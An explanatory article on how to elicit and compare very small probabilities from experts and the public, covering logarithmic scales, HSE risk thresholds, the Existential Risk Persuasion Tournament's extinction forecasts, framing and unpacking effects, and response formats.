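# Eliciting and distinguishing very small probabilities from experts and language models

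## What very small probabilities are and why a factor of 100 matters

Eliciting a probability means asking someone how likely an event is and recording the number they give. Engineers, doctors and intelligence analysts do this when they have no record of how often the event happens. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will also answer such questions. The number given in answer is called a *stated probability*. A person's stated probability may differ from what the person believes, and for rare events the difference can be very large.

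Very small probabilities range from about 1% down to one in a million and lower. They matter for dam failures, reactor accidents, engineered pandemics and human extinction, where the harm would be so great that even a slight chance deserves attention. People, including researchers, have little practice with them. The economist Ezra Karger said in an interview that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80% (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024).

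### Percentages, odds and powers of ten

The same probability can look quite different depending on how one writes it.

| Percentage | 1-in-X | Power of ten | Odds | Expected deaths if the event would kill a billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 10⁻² | 1 to 99 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 1 to 999 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 9,999 | 100,000 |
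| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 999,999 | 1,000 |

People often call the 1-in-X form "odds". Strictly, the odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). At 50% the odds are 1, and at 90% they are 9. For small probabilities, the divisor is so close to 1 that the odds nearly equal the probability. At 1% the odds are 0.0101, and at 0.01% they are 0.00010001.

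Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. Suppose someone learns a fact that is 100 times more likely to turn up if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their odds should go up by a factor of 100, wherever they started. A probability of 0.01% becomes about 1%, and a probability of 1% becomes about 50%. Moving from 0.01% to 1% therefore takes about as much evidence as moving from 1% to 50%, even though the first is a change of about 1 percentage point and the second is a change of 49.

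A logarithmic scale fixes this by giving equal space to equal ratios. Each step along it multiplies or divides by the same number, usually ten, and a factor of ten is called an *order of magnitude*. The base-ten logarithms of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% are −2, −4 and −6, so on this scale 0.01% is two orders of magnitude from both 1% and 0.0001%.

Compare a slider ten centimetres long that runs from 0% to 100%. The mark for 1% is one millimetre from the left-hand end. The mark for 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre from it, and no hand could separate that from the mark for 0.0001%, or from zero. If the slider moves in whole percentages, someone who believes 0.01% has to choose between 0% and 1%. One answer declares the event impossible and the other overstates the belief a hundredfold. (Zero has no place on a logarithmic scale at all: one can go on dividing by ten forever without reaching it.)

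### What the factor does to a decision

The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. For a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, a probability of 1% gives 10 million expected deaths and a probability of 0.01% gives 100,000. These figures are averages weighted by probability, not forecasts of the death toll, since the catastrophe will either kill about a billion people or not happen. A government can use them to compare an unlikely disaster with road accidents or hospital infections.

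Now suppose the government could spend £100 billion on a programme that removes a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. To decide whether the programme is worth the money, it needs a value for each death avoided. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* gives one official British figure, about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote the guidance for inspectors of sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, and has since withdrawn it.

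If the probability is 1%, the programme cuts it to 0.9% and avoids a million expected deaths, a benefit worth £1.65 trillion, or more than sixteen times the cost. If the probability is 0.01%, the same programme avoids 10,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth £16.5 billion, or about a sixth of the cost. The programme breaks even at a probability of roughly 0.06%, or 1 in 1,650. An adviser who says "about 1%" but would as readily have said "about 0.01%" has therefore not helped the government decide.

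HSE expects a company to pay for a precaution unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, so it can require a precaution that costs more than the benefit is worth. Its guidance mentions ten times the benefit as a possible ceiling for risks near the intolerable limit. With the full factor of ten, the threshold would drop to about 0.006%. The £100 billion programme would then pass at 0.01% too, but it would still fail for anyone whose estimate was 0.0001%.

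Under HSE's categories, a company must reduce an "intolerable" risk to an individual almost regardless of cost, while for a "broadly acceptable" one it can normally rely on established good practice. For accidents that could kill many people at once, the guidance placed the corresponding boundaries, above which a risk is intolerable and below which it is broadly acceptable, a factor of 100 apart. An estimate that is wrong by that factor can therefore put a chemical plant at the opposite end of the range in which costs are weighed.

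Some decisions depend on far smaller probabilities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines the suggestion that experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. The paper uses expected deaths as a measure of safety and considers requiring the probability to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, though it grants that the scientific benefits might make such a strict limit excessive. With eight billion people alive, 10⁻¹⁵ a year comes to one expected death every 125,000 years. On a scale of whole percentages, 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.01% both round to 0%.

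Even a 1% risk, at the upper end of the range, can justify large sacrifices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for someone's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, models a "benevolent social planner", an imagined decision-maker who looks after everyone's welfare. With a risk of about 1%, which the paper puts at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, the planner would still give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to eliminate it. This conclusion depends on the 1% estimate being accurate.

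### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to collect such figures systematically is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, held it from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, and 89 superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about the next year or two, had been highly accurate.

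Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, and the organisers paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

The table below gives the median answers (half the group answered higher and half lower) for events by 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that field.

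| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | about 2 |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The two groups agreed only in the last row, where geology and astronomy provide events to count, and both gave 1 in 25,000. So the experts did not give high probabilities for everything, and both groups could go well below 1% when they had grounds to.

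Whether the gap on AI is large depends on the scale. It is under three percentage points, which seems small, but the higher estimate is about eight times the lower, and so are the expected losses calculated from it. The scale also affects how much the debate seems to have narrowed the gap. At the start, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. The difference then fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, while the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger thinks the right measure depends on the use, with ratios mattering more for calculating expected damage and percentage points mattering more for a policy that aims to bring a risk below a fixed level. In their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed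 the other's view.

The AI experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by less than one order of magnitude, but they fall on opposite sides of a limit that HSE uses. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit for a risk that others impose on a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Extinction would kill everybody, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the AI experts' 3% comes to about 1 in 2,600 a year, which is well over the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 1 in 20,000, which is under it. HSE never meant the limit for this purpose, and the limit doesn't account for the loss of all later generations.

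Some decisions are less sensitive to such differences. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether the benefits of scientific progress outweigh the new dangers it brings, using the tournament's forecasts of engineered pandemics. The superforecasters' figures imply an added yearly risk of death of 0.0021%, and the experts' imply 0.0385%. The groups differ by a factor of 18, but both figures are below the break-even point of 0.16%, so on this comparison the benefits outweigh the dangers either way. Other results in the study do depend on whose forecasts are used. Karger advises running a calculation with both sets and being less confident in any conclusion that changes.

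The record so far doesn't show which group is right. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and participants' accuracy on them did not correlate with their estimates of the long-run risks.

### The public argument of September 2026

Figures of this kind reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported this alongside earlier estimates. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of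 extinction caused by AI at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a different and looser event.

Ten per cent in a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times HSE's limit for risk to the public. Many people understood the figure in roughly that way, as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Axios suggested that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If so, the speaker and the audience understood the same number differently, and a senator or an investor could not tell from the number alone which meaning was intended.

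### How the factor gets lost

A stated probability can be off by a factor of 100 because the belief behind it is vague. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed lower than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is around 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. One fact moved the estimate by more than a factor of ten, so the first guess did not reflect a firm belief. Karger also recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and then put it at "maybe like 15%".

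In other cases the belief is clear enough, but the response format cannot record it. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists five bands of likelihood for national emergencies: over 25%, 5–25%, 1–5%, 0.2–1% and under 0.2%. The scale is roughly logarithmic across the three middle bands, which each cover a factor of five. The bottom band has no lower limit, so an official who is sure of 0.1% and a colleague who is sure of 0.0001% will put their risks in the same band, even though the probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000. Formats can also change people's answers. Members of the public who had put AI extinction at 2% gave a median of one in 30 million after the tournament's researchers showed them examples of rare events with their probabilities.

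A person who has a fairly definite belief and is free to give any number may still round it. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.3% may write 1% because it is a familiar way of saying "small", or 0% because it is close enough for most purposes.

These cases can all produce the same written answer, "1%", yet they call for different treatment. A finer scale will help the official with the five bands, but someone whose belief is vague will report more digits without knowing any more.

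## Defining the event and preparing the people who judge it

An interviewer can at least ask a precise question, even if they can't make an expert's vague belief precise. "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" leaves out the time frame, the minimum number of deaths, and the part AI must play in them. Two experts with identical beliefs could answer 1% and 0.01% because they pictured different events.

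### Time, severity and cause

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't say which people the figure describes. The guide recommends naming a group and a period, for example by saying that 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes each year. Human extinction has no comparable group of cases, so its definition depends more on the time window. "By the end of 2100" is better than "this century", which some people will read as the next hundred years.

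The definition of an event should also state its severity as a number. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to 5,000, which would require the death of 99.99994% of the eight billion people alive. When the organisers later asked for suggestions for their next tournament in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), a reader, Vasco Grilo, replied that many forecasters had probably been thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%. Such losses would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors, and Grilo thinks they are much more likely than a fall to 5,000. Grilo suggested asking about several thresholds, from the loss of a tenth of humanity to the loss of nearly all of it, which would show where a forecaster's probabilities drop.

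The event definition needs a rule for cases with more than one cause. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a missile attack and a government fires its nuclear weapons in response. The deaths could count under AI, under nuclear war, or under both. If they count under both, adding the probability for AI to the probability for nuclear war would count such cases twice.

### Converting between time windows

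Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance of extinction within 75 years. If the risk is the same every year, call it *h*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving all 75 is (1 − h)⁷⁵, so

1 − (1 − h)⁷⁵ = 0.01.

This gives an h of about 0.013%, or roughly 1 in 7,500 a year. Dividing 1% by 75 gives almost the same answer, and this shortcut works well when the total is small. For a total of 50%, it gives 0.67% a year instead of the correct 0.92%.

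Now suppose the expert also gives 1% for the coming year alone. If the risk is constant from year to year, the two answers imply yearly risks that differ by a factor of about 75, and a 1% risk every year would add up to 53% over the whole period. Both answers could be right only if nearly all the risk fell in the coming year, and few people who give both answers mean that.

Real risks needn't be steady. An expert may think that most of the danger from AI will come in one decade, after which people will either have solved the problem or not. The conversion is still useful, because the expert can see what a steady risk would look like and explain any difference. However the risk is spread over time, an event can't be less likely over a long period than over a shorter period inside it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives the example of a person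 who thinks war within three years is less likely than war in each individual year. People can make the same mistake with places, by judging a war somewhere in the world less likely than a war in each particular region.

The window also affects how seriously people take a risk. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, review evidence that managers of a plant with a 25-year life are far more likely to take earthquakes seriously when told that the chance is 1 in 4 over the whole period than when told that it is 1 in 100 in any year. The two risks are nearly the same, since a steady 1% a year comes to 22% over 25 years. Drivers, similarly, are more willing to wear seat belts when told of a one-in-three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving than when told of a 0.00001 chance on each trip. These two figures match for a driver who makes about 40,000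 trips in that time, or a little over two a day.

A longer window can therefore bring the probability into a range that people have some feeling for. It can also make them more concerned even though the risk hasn't changed, so it is sensible to ask about the period that matters for the decision and use another period as a check. The phrase "100-year event" is best avoided. The same review reports that people who live on flood plains often say they have just had their 100-year flood and so won't have another for a while, but if the yearly chance is 1%, it is still 1% in the year after a flood.

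### Checking nested events

If every extinction also counts as a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, extinction can't be more likely than such a catastrophe. Similarly, extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Both comparisons require consistent definitions. Under the tournament's five-year limit, for example, an extinction through two centuries of falling birth rates would not have counted as a catastrophe.

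An interviewer learns more by dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe than by checking which is larger. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe imply that about one catastrophe in nine would end in extinction. The experts' 6% and 20% imply three in ten. These are group medians, so it is possible that no participant held either view. Many experts will find it easier to judge whether three in ten sounds right than whether 6% does.

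Stan Pinsent, another reader who replied to the organisers, proposed showing forecasters such ratios as they answer. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics would see that natural pandemics make up 80% of their estimated biological risk, and could then change either number.

Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe also catches rounding that the order check misses. A person who writes 1% for both passes the order check, but the answers imply that every catastrophe would kill practically everyone. The person has probably rounded at least one of the answers.

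Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think such checks are especially valuable when nobody can measure accuracy directly, as with extinction. But the checks only constrain the ratios between an expert's answers. An expert who answers 0.01% and 0.09% passes as easily as one who answers 1% and 9%, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

### Why a list of causes raises the answer

An interviewer may list the ways an event could happen so that the expert does not overlook any. This is called *unpacking*, and it tends to raise the judged probability even though the event stays the same.

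Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events. "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident" cover exactly the same cases, but the longer description brings more of them to mind. In the theory, each description has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person can think of for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

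s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's support for "a catastrophe caused by AI" is 1 and their support for "no such catastrophe" is 99. The person will say 1%. The interviewer then mentions engineered viruses, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and "anything else", which together have a support of 3. The answer rises to 3 / 102, or 2.9%. If the interviewer had instead listed ways to prevent a catastrophe, and this had doubled the support for "no such catastrophe", the answer would have fallen to 0.5%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking works in both directions. They also found that people's probabilities for two opposite possibilities add up to 100%, while their probabilities for the separate parts of an event add up to more than their probability for the whole event.

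The way an interviewer divides a list of categories also affects the probabilities people give. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. Suppose an interviewer asks what would cause human extinction if it happened, and lists "AI, nuclear war, pandemic, other". Each category starts at 25%. If the interviewer splits "pandemic" into natural and engineered, each of the five categories starts at 20%, so pandemics start at 40% in total.

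Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer a different explanation, in which people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. A person estimates how likely something is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the error-free answer would be P, the average answer is

P + d − 2dP.

A rare event has few real cases to miss and many non-cases to mistake for real ones, so errors mostly push the answer up. Suppose d is 1%. Someone whose error-free answer would be 0.01% will say about 1.01% on average, and someone whose error-free answer would be 0.0001% will say about 1.0001%. Their beliefs differ a hundredfold, but their answers are almost the same. Averaging over more people won't recover the difference, because everyone's errors push the answer in the same direction.

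Each new question adds the error d again, so the answers for n separate parts of an event add up to (n − 1)d more than the answer for the whole. With five parts and a d of 1%, the excess is four percentage points, which is small for an event with a probability of 50% but is 400 times the probability of an event at 0.01%.

Costello and Watts tested the idea with a sum in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability of both, minus the probability of at least one, must equal zero. People's individual answers are usually biased, but in two experiments the sum averaged very close to zero. That would be hard to explain if people used unrelated rules of thumb for each answer. The model fits extinction less well, since nobody has memories of extinctions to count, although Costello and Watts mean the argument to cover random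 error from any source.

Both theories give an interviewer reason not to ask about each cause separately and add up the answers. Neither settles whether an expert's estimate of the total is more accurate before or after going through the list of causes. An expert who forgot a cause will answer too low at first, and one who is swayed by vivid examples will answer too high afterwards. It seems best to ask for the total, go through the list, ask for the total again and keep both numbers.

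Earlier research found that listing the pathways to an outcome can also lower people's estimates of its likelihood if each pathway comes with a probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* followed this up with six experiments, in which part of the effect came from a small proportion of participants who gave very low answers. Some participants hadn't realised what the total probability was, and the effect shrank when the researchers helped them understand the information. If an expert has to see separate figures, the interviewer should show the total beside them.

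### How well people judge rare causes of death

Most catastrophes have no known probability to check an answer against, but causes of death do. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used official American statistics for 41 causes, from botulism (about two deaths a year) to heart disease (about 738,000).

In one experiment, 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in town, compared pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause killed more people and how many times more. Most could pick the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people, but they estimated the ratios poorly. In ten of the pairs, one cause was about 100 times as common as the other, and the students' average estimates for these pairs ranged from 1.45 to 324. The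 typical student was wrong by a factor of 22.5 and the typical League member by a factor of 17.6.

In another experiment, students directly estimated how many people died from each cause a year. Forty first learned that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and 34 others learned that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The table shows some of the average estimates.

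| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate after the road-accident figure | Estimate after the electrocution figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Fireworks | 6 | 331 | 77 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the road-accident group's estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 68. An American's yearly risk of dying from botulism was about 1 in 100 million, but the students' estimates imply 1 in 540,000 or 1 in 2.3 million, depending on which figure they had seen.

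The figure that people saw first had the most effect on their estimates for the rarest causes. The estimates for botulism and fireworks were more than four times as high in the road-accident group, while those for heart disease were only about 20% higher. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the students started from the number they were given and adjusted too little. People probably rely on such a number most when they know least about the subject, as with botulism. An interviewer who mentions a figure just to give an idea may therefore determine much of the answer.

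Random error of the kind that Costello and Watts describe could explain some of the overestimation of rare causes of death, but not why people misjudged equally common causes so differently. The students greatly underestimated asthma and diabetes relative to the general pattern, and overestimated tornadoes and floods. News coverage seems to be part of the reason. The local newspaper reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, even though homicide was less common.

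People did much better when comparing the frequencies of English words, even when one word was thousands of times as common as another. They can therefore use large ratios when they have often encountered the things they are comparing.

Unpacking had only a weak and inconsistent effect in these data. In the road-accident group, the average estimates for cancer, heart disease and stroke add up to about 84,000, more than the 81,000 for all disease. In the electrocution group, they add up to 70,000, well below the 98,000 for all disease. Participants had the whole list on one sheet and could change earlier answers to make them consistent. *Support Theory* also found weaker unpacking effects for frequencies than for probabilities.

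The researchers then tried to correct the errors by telling one group that vivid, memorable and widely reported causes tend to seem more common than they are, and asking the group to allow for this. Its answers were no better than those of people who had not been warned. In a second attempt, participants tried to improve an earlier group's wrong answer for each pair. Those who also received the explanation, with examples, moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who didn't. Explaining bias to experts is therefore unlikely to improve their estimates much.

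### Giving tiny numbers a context

To many people, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million both mean "almost never", although they differ by a factor of 100. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told members of the public the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and examined whether they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to do so, in particular comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale. These scenarios let people draw on their own feelings about more familiar risks, such as car accidents.

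The paper explains this by *evaluability*, the idea that people make little use of a number when they can't tell whether it is high or low. The review by Kunreuther and colleagues describes an experiment in which one group put a value on airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives, and another group, which didn't see that version, valued equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives. The second group gave the higher value because 98% sounds good, while 150 lives is hard to judge on its own.

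Research on COVID-19 also supports this. Participants in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* ranked the risks to different kinds of people much as experts did. Comparisons with other risks appeared to help them most with the lowest risks. Participants who were better with numbers gave lower assessments, especially of the smallest risks.

People in all these studies had to interpret a probability they were given, whereas an expert in an interview has to produce one, which is probably harder. The studies suggest that an expert may have a usable sense of which risks are larger before having any sense of the absolute numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite an earlier study, with only five subjects, in which people ranked accidents and crimes by frequency fairly well but estimated the frequencies themselves badly. An interviewer can therefore start by asking the expert to rank the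 risks, though comparison events shown beside the answer can change that answer a lot.

### Separating belief from concern

A person may judge a probability correctly and still give it too much or too little weight in a decision. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles whose probabilities they know. Even then, people act as though some small probabilities were larger than they are, and ignore others completely.

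People show both reactions when deciding whether to buy insurance. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that many people would pay nothing to insure against an unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability ambiguous, multiplying it by 1,000 barely changed what people would pay, and worry affected the amount much more than the probability people had in mind. We therefore can't infer from these payments how likely people thought the loss was.

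Forecasting Research Institute and Morris apply the same idea to forecasting. They say that people mostly treat very unlikely events as impossible but overweight them once asked about them, so asking changes the judgment it is meant to measure. This may well be true of forecasts, but prospect theory alone doesn't establish it, because the weight someone gives an outcome when choosing between gambles isn't a belief about how often that outcome happens.

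The distinction matters in an interview because experts know that someone will act on their answers. An expert who thinks a risk is 0.1% but believes the government should do far more about it may be tempted to say 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss the possibility that policymakers only pay attention to risks above some threshold, perhaps 1%. Some scholars would score forecasters more harshly for underestimating a risk to humanity than for overestimating it, since underestimation could be so much worse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock disagree. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be, because forecasts will lose credibility if people distort them to prompt action. Raising a probability because the disaster would be terrible also counts the harm twice, since a cost-benefit calculation already multiplies the probability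 by the size of the disaster.

Experience can push people the other way. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported that people who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly, instead of reading a description, choose as if rare outcomes had less weight than they deserve. This is partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. If a type of plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, an engineer who works at one for 20 years has an 82% chance of never seeing one. The other 18% of engineers will see at least one, a rate of 5% or more, so hardly anyone's own career will suggest the true rate of 1%. Such experience distorts the belief itself as well as the weight people give it, and an interviewer can help by supplying records from many plants.

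According to *High impact low probability events*, a research review, people often neglect rare events before a catastrophe and overestimate how likely similar ones are afterward, when the images are vivid. It is therefore worth asking experts which past events came to mind as they made their estimates.

### A briefing for experts

The procedure below puts these findings in an order an interviewer can follow. The checks in step 6 follow from logic, while the practice in step 3 is a proposal from Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who want forecasters to estimate probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before they estimate real ones.

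1. Send the question in advance, with its dates, severity threshold and rule for mixed causes. Ask the expert to restate it and to say whether two or three borderline cases would count.
2. Explain that the answer should be the expert's belief about how likely the event is. Questions about what to do, and how cautious to be, come later.
3. Practise on several events with known probabilities, some of them far below 1%, and give the correct figure after each answer. Don't offer a single figure as a guide.
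4. Ask the expert to put the main risks in order before giving any numbers.
5. Ask for the probability of the event. Then go through the ways in which it could happen and could fail to happen, and ask again.
6. Ask about a different time window and about a more severe version of the event. Do the conversions in front of the expert, who may then change any of the answers.
7. Record the first answers, the final ones and the reasons for any change.

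Suppose a virologist estimates a 1% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity in the next ten years, and the same chance over the next 75. The interviewer points out that 1% in ten years, at a steady rate, would come to about 7% in 75. The virologist expects vaccines to improve, so thinks much but not all of the danger comes early, and changes the estimates to 0.8% and 2%. The interviewer then asks what fraction of such pandemics would leave only 5,000 people alive. The virologist says perhaps one in a thousand, which makes the chance of extinction over the 75 years 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Earlier in the interview, the virologist had put it at 0.1%, which is fifty times as high, so the virologist has to decide which answer to give up.

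## Choosing a response format for people

The virologist's two estimates of extinction, 0.1% and 0.002%, both round to 0% on a form that takes only whole percentages. An interviewer can preserve the difference with a format that allows smaller numbers. But changing the format can itself shift people's answers by far more than a factor of 100.

| Format | What the person does | Smallest answer above zero |
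|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | Picks a number from 0 to 100 | 1% |
| Open text | Writes any number | No limit |
| Slider | Drags a marker along a line from 0% to 100% | About 1% |
| Buttons with ranges | Picks a range, such as 1–5% | The lowest range, often "under 1%" |
| 1-in-X | Fills in X | No limit |
| Frequency | Says how many cases there would be in a fixed group | One case, which is 1% in a group of 100 |
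| Logarithmic scale | Marks a line on which equal steps multiply the probability by equal amounts | The lowest mark |
| Magnifier scale | Marks a line from 0% to 100%, or an enlarged drawing of its first 1% | The lowest mark in the enlarged part |

A slider is less precise than the table suggests. *Touching beliefs* compares a touchscreen slider with a method that uses beans to express probabilities. Someone who wants to answer 50% may stop the slider at 49% by mistake, so the researchers counted slider answers within 2.5 percentage points of 0%, 50% or 100% as those round numbers. This rounding is reasonable for their question about the chance of being alive with diabetes in 20 years, but for a rare event it would turn every answer up to 2.5% into zero.

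Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, found that people gave their highest ratings to surveys with a linear visual scale, which they answered by marking a line, whether or not they were good with numbers. Answers in every format correlated with people's health and health behaviour, and the visual scales seemed to do slightly better than open text.

A logarithmic scale needs a separate box for zero. In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,848 homeowners, most of whom lived behind dikes built to withstand a flood expected once in 1,250 or 2,000 years. The homeowners could estimate the return period (the average number of years between floods) on a logarithmic scale or tick "never". An earlier survey had shown people the legal safety standard beside the scale, but Mol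 and colleagues left it out because it could act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls answers towards it. Many homeowners still overestimated the probability of a flood.

### The tournament's public survey

The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures are between the superforecasters' medians and the experts' medians.

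In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked respondents from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". They first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. The ratios between the two surveys are

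0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000 for extinction, and

0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

Both differences are close to six orders of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

Neither set of answers looks like a considered belief. The respondents' 1 in 15 million makes extinction from all causes less likely than a random baby becoming president. It is also 600 times lower than the 1 in 25,000 that both superforecasters and experts gave for natural causes alone. But the median for AI hardly changed as a share of the median for all causes, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People seem to have had some idea of how the two risks compared, but almost none of their absolute size.

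The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the surveys can't show which mattered. Most percentages in daily life lie between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely but possible may write 1% or 2%, which sounds low for a percentage. The same person probably knows the 1-in-X form from lotteries, where "extremely unlikely" means one in many millions. The examples could also have lowered the answers, since a list that includes 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million makes such answers seem normal and encourages people to put extinction near the bottom. The 1-in-X question also came later, so the order may have mattered too.

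Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about its report on the tournament. One expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples. Another thought the examples probably mattered more than the format, and offered a small bet on it.

An experiment could settle the bet by assigning new participants at random to four groups:

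| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | Group A | Group B |
| **1-in-X** | Group C | Group D |

The effect of the format alone should be measured as the ratio of A's median to C's, and the effect of the examples alone as the ratio of A's median to B's, since the answers will range over many orders of magnitude. Suppose A's median is 5%, B's is 0.005% and C's is 0.5%. The examples have then lowered the answer by a factor of 1,000 and the format by a factor of 10. If the two effects simply multiply, D's median should be 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. If it is 1 in 15 million instead, combining the format and the examples has lowered the answer by a further factor of 75.

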